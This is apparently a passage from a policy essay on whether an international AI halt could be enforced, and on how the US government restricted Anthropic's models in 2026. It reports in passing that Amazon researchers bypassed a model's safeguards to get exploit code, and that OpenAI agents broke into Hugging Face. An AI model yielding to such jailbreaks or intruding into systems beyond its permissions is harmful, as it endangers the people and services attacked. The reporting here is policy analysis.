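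A council of two rivals, the United States and China, seems more likely to deadlock than to become tyrannical. Both members would have to consent to a challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a suspected secret site. The country concerned would then have to open the site within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. But the United States could veto an inspection in Nevada and China could veto one in Xinjiang, so the procedure would be least useful against the two countries best able to build a superintelligence. Each would have to rely on satellites, informants and the inspectors already stationed at the other's declared sites.

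### What nuclear and chemical inspectors may do

The idea of a challenge inspection comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose terms are tougher. Any member may demand one, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote against it within 12 hours. No member has ever demanded one. A demand is a public accusation and may expose the spy or satellite behind it. The convention's routine work has a better record. Members have declared 97 plants for making chemical weapons, and inspectors have confirmed that most of them have been destroyed.

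The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members. Members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. The agency monitors more than 700 sites with inspectors, about 1,400 cameras, and more than 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container or a room. Countries can also accept an additional protocol, which lets inspectors visit other places to look for undeclared material. The agency may ask for a special inspection when it suspects cheating, but it can't force its way in. North Korea refused one in 1993, and later left the treaty and built a bomb.

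| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply with the ban | Every member except five recognised nuclear powers | Every member | Every member |
| Routine checks | Declared nuclear material and sites | Declared weapons sites and some chemical plants | Clusters above 16 H100s, chip factories, medium-sized training runs |
| Who can send inspectors to a suspected secret site | The IAEA, if the country lets them in | Any member, unless three-quarters of the council object | The United States and China, if both agree |
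| Notice for leaving | 3 months | 90 days | 12 months, with the loss of AI hardware |

Nuclear control also offers a precedent for handling Taiwan's disputed status. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims it as a province and would hardly accept it as an equal member. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for its chip factories.

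### Whether the nuclear treaty worked

*The Perils of Pausing AI*, an article in the Free Beacon, argues that the record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main reason to reject a similar treaty for AI. Five countries were recognised as nuclear states when the treaty was ratified, and four more have the bomb today. The article argues that most American allies went without nuclear weapons because they trusted the United States to defend them, while North Korea and Pakistan ignored the treaty.

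Israel probably had its first bomb before the treaty took effect in 1970, so the number of countries that have built one since is closer to three. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so North Korea is the only country to have joined and then built a bomb. The number that defenders cite, more than 180 members without a bomb, overstates the treaty's effect because most of those countries would never have tried to build one. The best evidence of its effect comes from the countries that could have. South Korea had a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, gave it up under American pressure and joined the treaty in 1975.

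South Korea's history supports the Free Beacon's view that American power mattered more than the text. The AI draft also relies on great powers pressuring other countries, so this weakens the case for it less than it may seem to. But it does mean the AI treaty would be worth little if either Washington or Beijing lost interest.

The AI treaty would also have to work better than the nuclear one. People have lived with nine nuclear states for about twenty years, but advocates of a halt believe that one superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone.

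AI is also harder to control than nuclear weapons because the same product, a more capable general model, could be both what governments fear and what customers want. A country that gives up nuclear weapons can still have nuclear power stations. The draft softens the effect of an AI halt by letting members keep their chips and existing models, but they would have to forgo better models.

A bomb-maker needs fresh uranium or plutonium for each bomb, but anyone who steals a model can copy it at almost no cost. Nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and find microscopic particles of uranium long after someone has moved the equipment, but a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as it did before. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed AI agreements and found that their drafters concentrated more on watching known chips than on finding hidden ones, the task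 that becomes impossible first. AI is easier to inspect in one respect, because many countries have uranium in the ground but very few can make an advanced chip.

### Persuading or starving the holdouts

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Two governments could therefore begin a halt, but they would soon need nearly everyone else to join.

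Members would first use trade to put pressure on non-members. They would sell them no AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and would need the technical body's permission to sell them any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in current phones and laptops. This could severely hurt a country with no chip industry of its own, and most of the harm would fall on people who have nothing to do with AI. Few governments could hold out for long if the technical body blocked all these sales. But a country that had already bought AI chips could keep using them for several years, and an embargo would have less effect on China, which has a growing chip industry.

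Matthew Barnett expects countries to defect from a halt as they do from tax agreements, but for much larger gains. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, in the online supplement to their book, that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to defect. They point out that even North Korea hasn't used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know that nobody would win. They allow that some government might gamble if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but they think those odds are far too optimistic.

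That concession is awkward for the treaty. Scher and colleagues hope to persuade governments that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. But a government that believes in a 10 per cent chance is close to the kind that Yudkowsky and Soares expect might gamble. Some of the countries that joined because of this argument, which would attract the most members, would therefore be of doubtful loyalty, and the other members would have to use threats as well as reasons to keep them in.

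### When a threat means an air strike

In his 2023 article for Time, Yudkowsky proposed that governments enforce a ban by air strike if necessary. He and Soares take the same position in the supplement. They write that military force "may be required" if a country is determined to press ahead, and that saving humanity would justify limited action, or even war if the other side chose to escalate. They want governments to say this plainly in advance, so that no leader miscalculates and the force is never needed.

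The MIRI draft sets out a procedure for this. Members would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. If those failed, or if time was short, any member with credible evidence could hack a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The attacker would have to keep the action proportionate, explain it publicly and stop once the threat was over. It could not annex territory or overthrow a government. These rules would also apply to attacks on countries that had never signed the treaty.

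A government could easily get the evidence wrong. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that inspectors later found no longer existed. The draft also presumes that anyone who trains above its limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. That presumption would cover a country that trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 for its own civil service. The proportionality requirement should protect such a country from bombing, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether an attack was proportionate. The council would review the attack afterwards, and since it acts only by consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

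The legal basis is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and extend it to pre-emptive action. But Article 51 is about armed attacks, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. A country outside the treaty would not have agreed to the wider reading.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Scher and colleagues add the Stuxnet cyberweapon, which wrecked many of Iran's centrifuges, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. No world government ordered any of these attacks, and none led to a world war. The attacks are weaker evidence that force solves the problem. Fifteen months after the strike on Iran, Trump and Xi Jinping were still calling on Iran to honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set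 up AI safety channel*.

Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. When North Korea tested one in 2006, the Security Council responded with sanctions, which didn't stop the programme. A strike might destroy a data centre in a country that couldn't hit back, but a strike on China, Russia or the United States could start a nuclear war, so the treaty's last resort is least credible against its most important members.

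If one of them did leave, the treaty would probably collapse without a war. The United States left a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, saying that Russia was breaking it, and neither side attacked the other. Scher and colleagues mention a less violent safeguard, in which American and Chinese officials would fit switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's large clusters. A country that left would then lose its AI chips without being attacked. But each government would have to let its main rival shut down much of its economy at will, and trust that no hacker would find the switch.

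### China and the United States in late 2026

The draft depends on two countries, and neither has offered to halt AI development. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" to the world, as quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

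The next day, a reporter asked Guo how China assessed the risks. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) quotes him calling for countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards" to keep AI from getting out of control. He said that no country or company could find a solution alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel. He also pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework, which its regulators had published the day before, but he proposed no limit on how capable AI may become.

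The harshest Chinese criticism came in an editorial in the state-backed newspaper Global Times. It accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. The complaint is about unequal terms, and Amodei had given it some grounds by combining his call for restraint with a warning about China. The MIRI draft would remove the inequality by giving China a veto and the same limits as the United States. But its two-member council fits poorly with Guo's preference for the United Nations, and equal terms wouldn't help if China simply wants to keep developing AI.

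Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to begin a regular dialogue. Scher and colleagues recommend a hotline of this kind as one of the early steps. At the same summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it led China by at least a year and meant to stay ahead. He is right that the United States would lose its lead under the draft, as Scher and colleagues admit. Whether the lead is worth keeping depends on how dangerous the next models are, and Trump has called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

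The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control at all times, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports. But they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement and said competition between the two countries would not affect it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That same week, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

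Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Statements by the American and Chinese leaders support his view. Chan adds that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, so the same confidence that rules out a freeze may help with smaller agreements.

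### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying for one of these. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a "tipping point" at which AI might improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

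1. People can control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public, for example in medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

None of this would create a world body or authorise anyone to bomb a data centre. It also wouldn't cap training compute or stop any company from building a more capable model.

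The timetable is slow for a danger Burnham considers so close. Leaders would sign the compact at a summit in November 2027, and he has acknowledged that the world can't wait until then to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. American support is uncertain. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

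The first guardrail could be stricter than it looks. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. If developers had to show that people could still step in, they might be unable to release such a system, or even to finish training it. Burnham has not said who would decide that a developer had failed that test, or who could order it to stop.

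## Whether powers taken to stop a danger stay limited

Even a carefully drafted AI law sets only the powers a government starts with. Thiel, Sacks and Ball expect officials to find other uses for powers granted to prevent catastrophe. Earlier restrictions in other fields give some idea of how often this happens. A more direct test came in 2026, when the American government began controlling the release of AI models without a law written for that purpose.

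### Four earlier restrictions

In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. As far as anyone knows, they did. The pause ended the following February at a conference in Asilomar, California, where biologists agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, made the precautions a condition of its grants in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years. Congress debated several bills to regulate the field and passed none. The NIH's advisory committee later expanded its role to review trials of human gene therapy, but the agency ended those reviews in 2019.

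Governments have enforced bans on human cloning and germline editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit, without watching would-be parents. Both procedures need a laboratory and a fertility clinic. By 2020 about 75 countries forbade doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The United States relied partly on budget laws, which Congress used from the end of 2015 to stop the FDA from considering applications for such trials. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose DNA he had edited, and a third child followed. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

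Drug laws ban something that millions of people want to do and can do at home. American police can't find drugs by visiting a few known sites, so they depend on informants, searches and intercepted calls. Several of their powers spread. Around 1990 Congress let the Pentagon give surplus military equipment to police forces for drug enforcement, and some years later it extended the scheme to all police work. From 1992 to 2013 the Drug Enforcement Administration collected records of Americans' calls to as many as 116 countries, using subpoenas that no judge had to approve. In 2023 about 70 million Americans still used a drug that was illegal under federal law, most often cannabis, and overdoses killed more than 100,000. Drug use might be higher without these laws.

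After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government was looking for a very small number of people hiding among everyone else. The USA PATRIOT Act let investigators search a home and tell the occupant only later. Of 11,129 requests for such searches in the 2013 fiscal year, 51 concerned terrorism, and most concerned drugs. Under Section 215 of the Act, the NSA secretly collected records of the phone calls of millions of Americans. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2014 that it knew of no terrorism investigation in which this programme had made a concrete difference. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it.

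| Restriction | Visibility of the activity | People who wanted to do it | Powers created | Spread to other uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | High: laboratories that needed grants and published their work | Probably hundreds | None at first, then conditions on grants | Slight: gene therapy reviews, later dropped | Held for seven months |
| Bans on human cloning and germline editing | Fairly high: needs a clinic and leads to a birth | Very few | Criminal bans abroad; American limits on funding and trials | Little | Three known edited children, no confirmed clone |
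| US drug prohibition | Low | Tens of millions | Searches, wiretaps, seizure of property | Wide: general policing, bulk call records | Mostly failed to stop drug use |
| US surveillance after 2001 | Very low | Very few | Delayed-notice searches, bulk collection | Wide: mainly drug cases | Disputed; little evidence that the phone programme helped |

### Which of them AI resembles

Training a frontier model is, for now, about as visible as gene splicing was in 1974, and few organisations can do it. But far more money is at stake. Berg's colleagues postponed a few experiments for seven months, and hardly anyone has ever wanted to clone a person. Anthropic alone was worth $965 billion at its last funding round in May 2026, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. No comparable fortune depended on either biological restriction, so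 scientists' willingness to comply is little evidence of whether AI companies would comply with a halt.

Open-weight models are more like drugs, because people can keep one at home, many want to, and if the police close down one supplier, another can take its place. Secret research on training methods is more like terrorism to police, because few people would do it and investigators would have to search the records of many innocent researchers to find them.

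In these four cases, powers spread furthest where the forbidden activity was hard to see. This supports the case for an early halt, because if the hardware needed for training shrinks enough to fit in a back room, enforcement will look more like the war on drugs than the NIH's grant conditions.

Fear could explain the pattern just as well. Recombinant DNA hadn't hurt anybody by 1974, whereas Congress passed the PATRIOT Act six weeks after attacks that killed nearly 3,000 people. If fear matters more than visibility, governments might take sweeping powers after an AI disaster even if every data centre was still easy to find. Four cases are too few to tell which explanation is right. Either way, it would be safer to write the rules before a disaster.

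The surveillance laws also show that an expiry date can end a power, but may take years to do so. Section 215 had one, and Congress renewed it several times before letting it lapse in 2020. Until 2013 most of the public didn't know what the government was using it for, so Congress was under little pressure to let it expire. The power to search a home and tell the occupant later had no expiry date and is still law. Carlsmith's suggestion of sunset clauses for AI powers therefore works best together with his other suggestion, transparency, because voters can't object to uses they don't know about.

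### A request, then an order

The American government's first intervention in 2026 was only a request. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April and gave it to a limited group of partners, the White House asked the company not to widen that group. Transformer, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials were apparently worried that malicious users would gain access to the model's hacking abilities, and that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. The second worry is more about the government's own access than about public safety. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but it was already in a dispute with the Pentagon and had good reason not to start another. Dean Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

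President Trump then signed an order setting up a formal but voluntary process. He had first delayed it, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the NSA decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing by that order anyway, since he would have needed either an existing statute or a new one.

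Ten days later, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models. On 9 June the company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent it a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the effect as a global kill switch.

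Anthropic could not tell which users were American, so it could have kept serving Americans only by checking every user's nationality. A rule for one company can therefore lead to checks on millions of people, even if the officials who write it have no interest in watching them.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks said that this amounted to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replies in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an obvious interest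 in that result, but the claim is specific enough for anyone with Amazon's report to check. If it is right, withdrawing Fable did very little to keep dangerous knowledge from hackers.

The legal basis was uncertain too, since the government didn't publish it. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce most likely relied on export rules under a 2018 law. These rules let officials send one company a letter that immediately requires it to get a licence, with no public consultation. They also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, and export rules haven't traditionally covered remote use of software. In January the House of Representatives had passed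 a bill to extend the rules to some remote use, which suggests they didn't already cover it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also doubts that the rules apply. The government lifted the controls before any court ruled on them.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique Amazon found, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

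In less than three weeks, the government had obtained concessions that a licensing law would normally have to spell out. Bove quotes Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, as saying that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a standard that could cover much more than hacking.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The government next asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models, and on 26 June the company previewed them to a small group of partners. OpenAI went along with the request but objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. On 8 July the administration allowed a broad launch.

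The testing framework that Trump had ordered was reportedly ready in early August, but the administration declined to publish it, according to Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed some of what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

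Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test of hacking ability might help hackers, and developers might train their models to score low on it. But these risks don't justify hiding the deadlines, the officials responsible or the way to appeal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that in June the administration itself didn't seem to know what a company would have to do before officials were comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

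Whether the framework is voluntary in practice depends on what happens to a company that declines. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, says the withdrawal of Fable shows that the framework is in effect mandatory, though he credits the administration with recognising that such powerful models need regulation. According to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Emil Michael, the vice chair of the White House's "Super Intelligence Task Force", later said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

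### One company under two statutes

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began before Mythos, over limits the company wanted to place on the state's use of Claude. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use". When Anthropic did not agree, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Pentagon offices had 180 days to remove its products, and contractors could no longer use them in Pentagon work. The government had never before applied this label to an American company, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

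Any customer may refuse to buy a product because of its terms, and an army has good reasons not to depend on a supplier that can veto an operation. But Hegseth went further than cancelling a contract by restricting what other companies could use.

He had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. The California case concerned a law about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. On 27 August the judge held that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith is not an adversary under that law. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) recounts.

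The other law, from 2018, is worded more loosely and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives didn't matter. The majority found no sign of retaliation, because the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy and broke with it only over the contract. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at hostile or deceptive conduct. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that, on the majority's reading, the government could designate almost any software company that can update its product or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

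Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it not to (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

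### Give the state no power, or write the law

One reading of these events is that governments will abuse any power over AI and so should have none. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argues that an administration that can hold up a company's revenue can also extract concessions from it, which might concern safety at first and speech later. The institute compares this with China, where the government decides what AI products may tell people. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two free-market policy analysts, object that nobody can tell when the government will next intervene. They expect companies to delay new models as a result, according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*.

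Conner gives two examples of what officials could do in secret under the present arrangements. They could make the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner", with early access to a model before an election, and refuse the Democrats the same status. They could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He doesn't claim that either has happened, and the framework's secrecy would make it hard to find out.

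Conner nevertheless draws the opposite conclusion to the James Madison Institute's. He wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress needs to set standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off. On this second reading, officials had so much discretion because no statute set out when they could act or what they had to prove. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the outcome "the worst version" of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after the model was on sale. Anthropic also wants binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. It would presumably benefit from them, since it has fared worst under the present system.

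The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that fought the encryption export controls of the 1990s, is closer to the first reading but doesn't fully adopt it. It calls the supply-chain designation unconstitutional retaliation. It also argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same free-speech problems as restricting encryption software did. Export controls, it adds, are especially open to abuse when officials impose them without clear standards. It thinks the Mythos models weren't dangerous enough to justify singling them out. But the EFF accepts that the risk of AI-assisted hacking may eventually justify limited rules, as long as they are rational and treat companies evenly.

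Congress never gave the state any of these powers for use on AI models. Officials used an export law, a procurement law and their ability to pressure a company, all of which would remain if Congress did nothing. Trump had disclaimed licensing in an order just ten days before the Commerce Department's letter. To take the powers away, Congress would have to pass a statute restricting the older laws, so the two camps are arguing about what a statute should contain.

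The second camp also has a problem, because officials can stretch a statute, as they did after 2001, when most American surveillance had a statutory basis. A new AI law could also leave the older powers in place, so that officials followed its procedures when it suited them and sent an export letter when it didn't. Conner tries to prevent this by requiring the same disclosure and court review whatever legal authority the government uses, but that wouldn't cover an informal request that a company is afraid to refuse.

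### Evidence that would settle it

The two supply-chain cases are the best evidence so far, because in both the Pentagon acted against Anthropic over the same dispute. Anthropic won under the more narrowly worded law and lost under the broader one. That supports the case for writing a law, provided it is narrow. The comparison is imperfect because the judges also disagreed about whether the government had retaliated. The narrow law also gave Anthropic limited protection, because the Pentagon could also use the broader one.

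The government's treatment of other companies is also evidence of its motive. In June it reportedly had no plans to place similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, which suggests a grudge against Anthropic. But two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, as it might under a more general policy. Both would make sense if officials were willing to restrict any leading model but were harsher on companies that refused. Records of which companies the government approached, what their models could do and how each responded would help to distinguish punishment from safety policy. The government has those records and could show them to a congressional committee without publishing the tests.

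The content of the demands would be even more informative. The publicly known conditions for releasing Fable all concern security, not the political speech that Sacks fears a regulator would try to control. There is still reason for concern because, as the Cato Institute notes, the Federal Trade Commission intends to act against AI companies whose products it considers ideologically biased, on the theory that such bias deceives consumers. That theory relies on a general consumer-protection law, so this is another case of an old, broad statute being applied to AI.

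If Congress passes a law on frontier models, how officials use it in the following years will test whether its powers stay limited. If the law's supporters are right, officials will follow its procedures, give reasons that match its criteria and obey the courts when they lose. If those who want to give the state no power are right, informal requests will continue and officials will interpret the criteria more and more loosely. It will probably take at least a decade to tell, since some of the widest uses of the drug and surveillance laws came years after Congress passed them.

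None of this shows directly how a government would use the much larger powers of a halt. The government's actions in 2026 involved a few companies and no surveillance of homes or private messages. But its leaders were prepared to bar contractors from using Claude after Anthropic refused to help with mass surveillance. Anyone designing a halt has to assume that officials like these may enforce it.

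## What the argument implies for ordinary AI regulation

Most of the AI laws that American legislators have passed or proposed wouldn't halt AI development. A critic can still use the surveillance argument against them, claiming either that they are futile because anything short of total control fails, or that they are a slippery slope because they build what total control would need.

These charges are hard to reconcile. A law that covers only a few large companies can't stop a determined outsider, but it also doesn't let officials monitor what the outsider does at home. It could lead to a police state only if somebody later widened it to cover nearly everyone.

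### Whether partial rules are pointless

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) sarcastically suggests that US limits on AI would be futile because China wouldn't adopt them. It says Dario Amodei wants Congress to set a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, then adds that China will surely do the same.

The joke is a good objection to a rule meant to ensure that nobody anywhere builds a certain system. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, a ban that bound only American companies might just change who built it. But many rules aim only to make accidents rarer at the companies they cover. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five leading developers has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that everyone else together adds another 2 per cent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 11.4 per cent. A law that halved the risk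 at the five companies and left everyone else's unchanged would cut that chance to 6.8 per cent.

If everyone else's share rose to 10 per cent, the same law would still cut the total risk by about four percentage points, from 18.6 to 14.4 per cent, but most of the remaining risk would come from people the law doesn't reach. The law would fail to reduce the risk only if some outsider were certain to cause the catastrophe anyway, and even then it might delay it.

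Dean Ball accepts much of the premise behind the futility charge but draws the opposite conclusion. In 80,000 Hours' *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (2025), he says the government can't fundamentally stop someone who sets out to build an open-weight model for making a bioweapon, and that trying to be sure of stopping everyone would cause "massive government intrusion into private life". So he would make it easy for most developers to do the right thing and rely on other defences against the rest. Intelligence agencies would look for malicious groups, DNA companies would screen their orders, and public health officials would monitor for new pathogens. He says officials talked about such problems in terms of "95% solutions" when he worked at the White House.

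Several imperfect defences can add up to a good one. If three independent checks each stopped 80 per cent of attempts, fewer than one attempt in a hundred would get past all of them. In practice the checks wouldn't be fully independent, since a group clever enough to evade one is more likely to evade the next. The approach also requires that people can still defend themselves after the first failure. They can after the release of a pathogen, but may not be able to against an uncontrolled superintelligence. The objection that partial rules are futile therefore has some force when the rules are offered as protection from extinction, but very little when they are offered as protection from hacking or bioweapons.

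### What a mild rule builds for a stronger one

The best evidence for the slippery slope comes from an advocate of restraint. Peter Barnett says that steering or slowing AI development takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. He wants governments to introduce measures now, including compulsory reports on AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and protection for whistleblowers. Outside audits and resident inspectors are further options. He calls his recommendations "initial infrastructure" that would make restraint possible if governments ever judged it necessary, so critics who call audits a step towards a halt are making the same claim he does.

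But the infrastructure that matters most for a halt is the means of finding and monitoring chips. Barnett concedes that rules based mainly on legal liability or company reports may not need it. Safety reports would help officials decide whether to call a halt, but would not give them a new way to enforce one.

Export law is more likely than disclosure law to lay the groundwork for illiberal state power. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills on chips and China, including one on chip security. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. Barnett also wants location tracking on new AI chips. The Act's sponsors wanted to stop smuggling to China, but anyone worried about a slippery slope has more reason to watch the Act than the disclosure laws.

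Shared infrastructure makes the next step easier, but it doesn't make it likely. Governments have registered cars for a century without confiscating everyone's car. But when Britain banned almost all private handguns in 1997, the police already knew who the legal owners were because each needed a certificate. A school massacre the year before had caused the ban, but the certificates made it simple to carry out.

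Recent AI bills fit the same pattern of legislators reacting to events. California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, and the state adopted the lighter SB 53 a year later. New York and Illinois then went further than SB 53 in some respects. The AI Kill Switch Act reached the House in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If incidents push legislators toward stricter regulation, then rules that prevent incidents could also prevent that escalation.

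### The measures under discussion

The table sets out six groups of measures, from those that give officials the least power to those that give them the most.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What officials could do | Who could overrule them | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act) | Large frontier developers | Read safety plans and incident reports, and seek fines | Courts | SB 53 in force; RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
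| Independent audits (Illinois's SB 315) | Large frontier developers | Enforce a yearly outside audit | Courts | Signed in July; audits begin in 2028 |
| Power to block a release (Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks) | Makers of the most advanced models | Stop the release of a model they judge unsafe | Federal courts | Under negotiation, with no text published by mid-September |
| Amodei's five principles | Frontier developers | Also block training and internal use, and impose a waiting period | Left for Congress to settle | An essay of 30 November |
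| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from a very costly model | Order them to restrict or shut it down after a dangerous incident | A federal appeals court | In a House committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Every person and organisation | Pause advanced AI, approve models, and supervise the destruction of banned ones | Courts, under general law | Introduced in September, with long odds |

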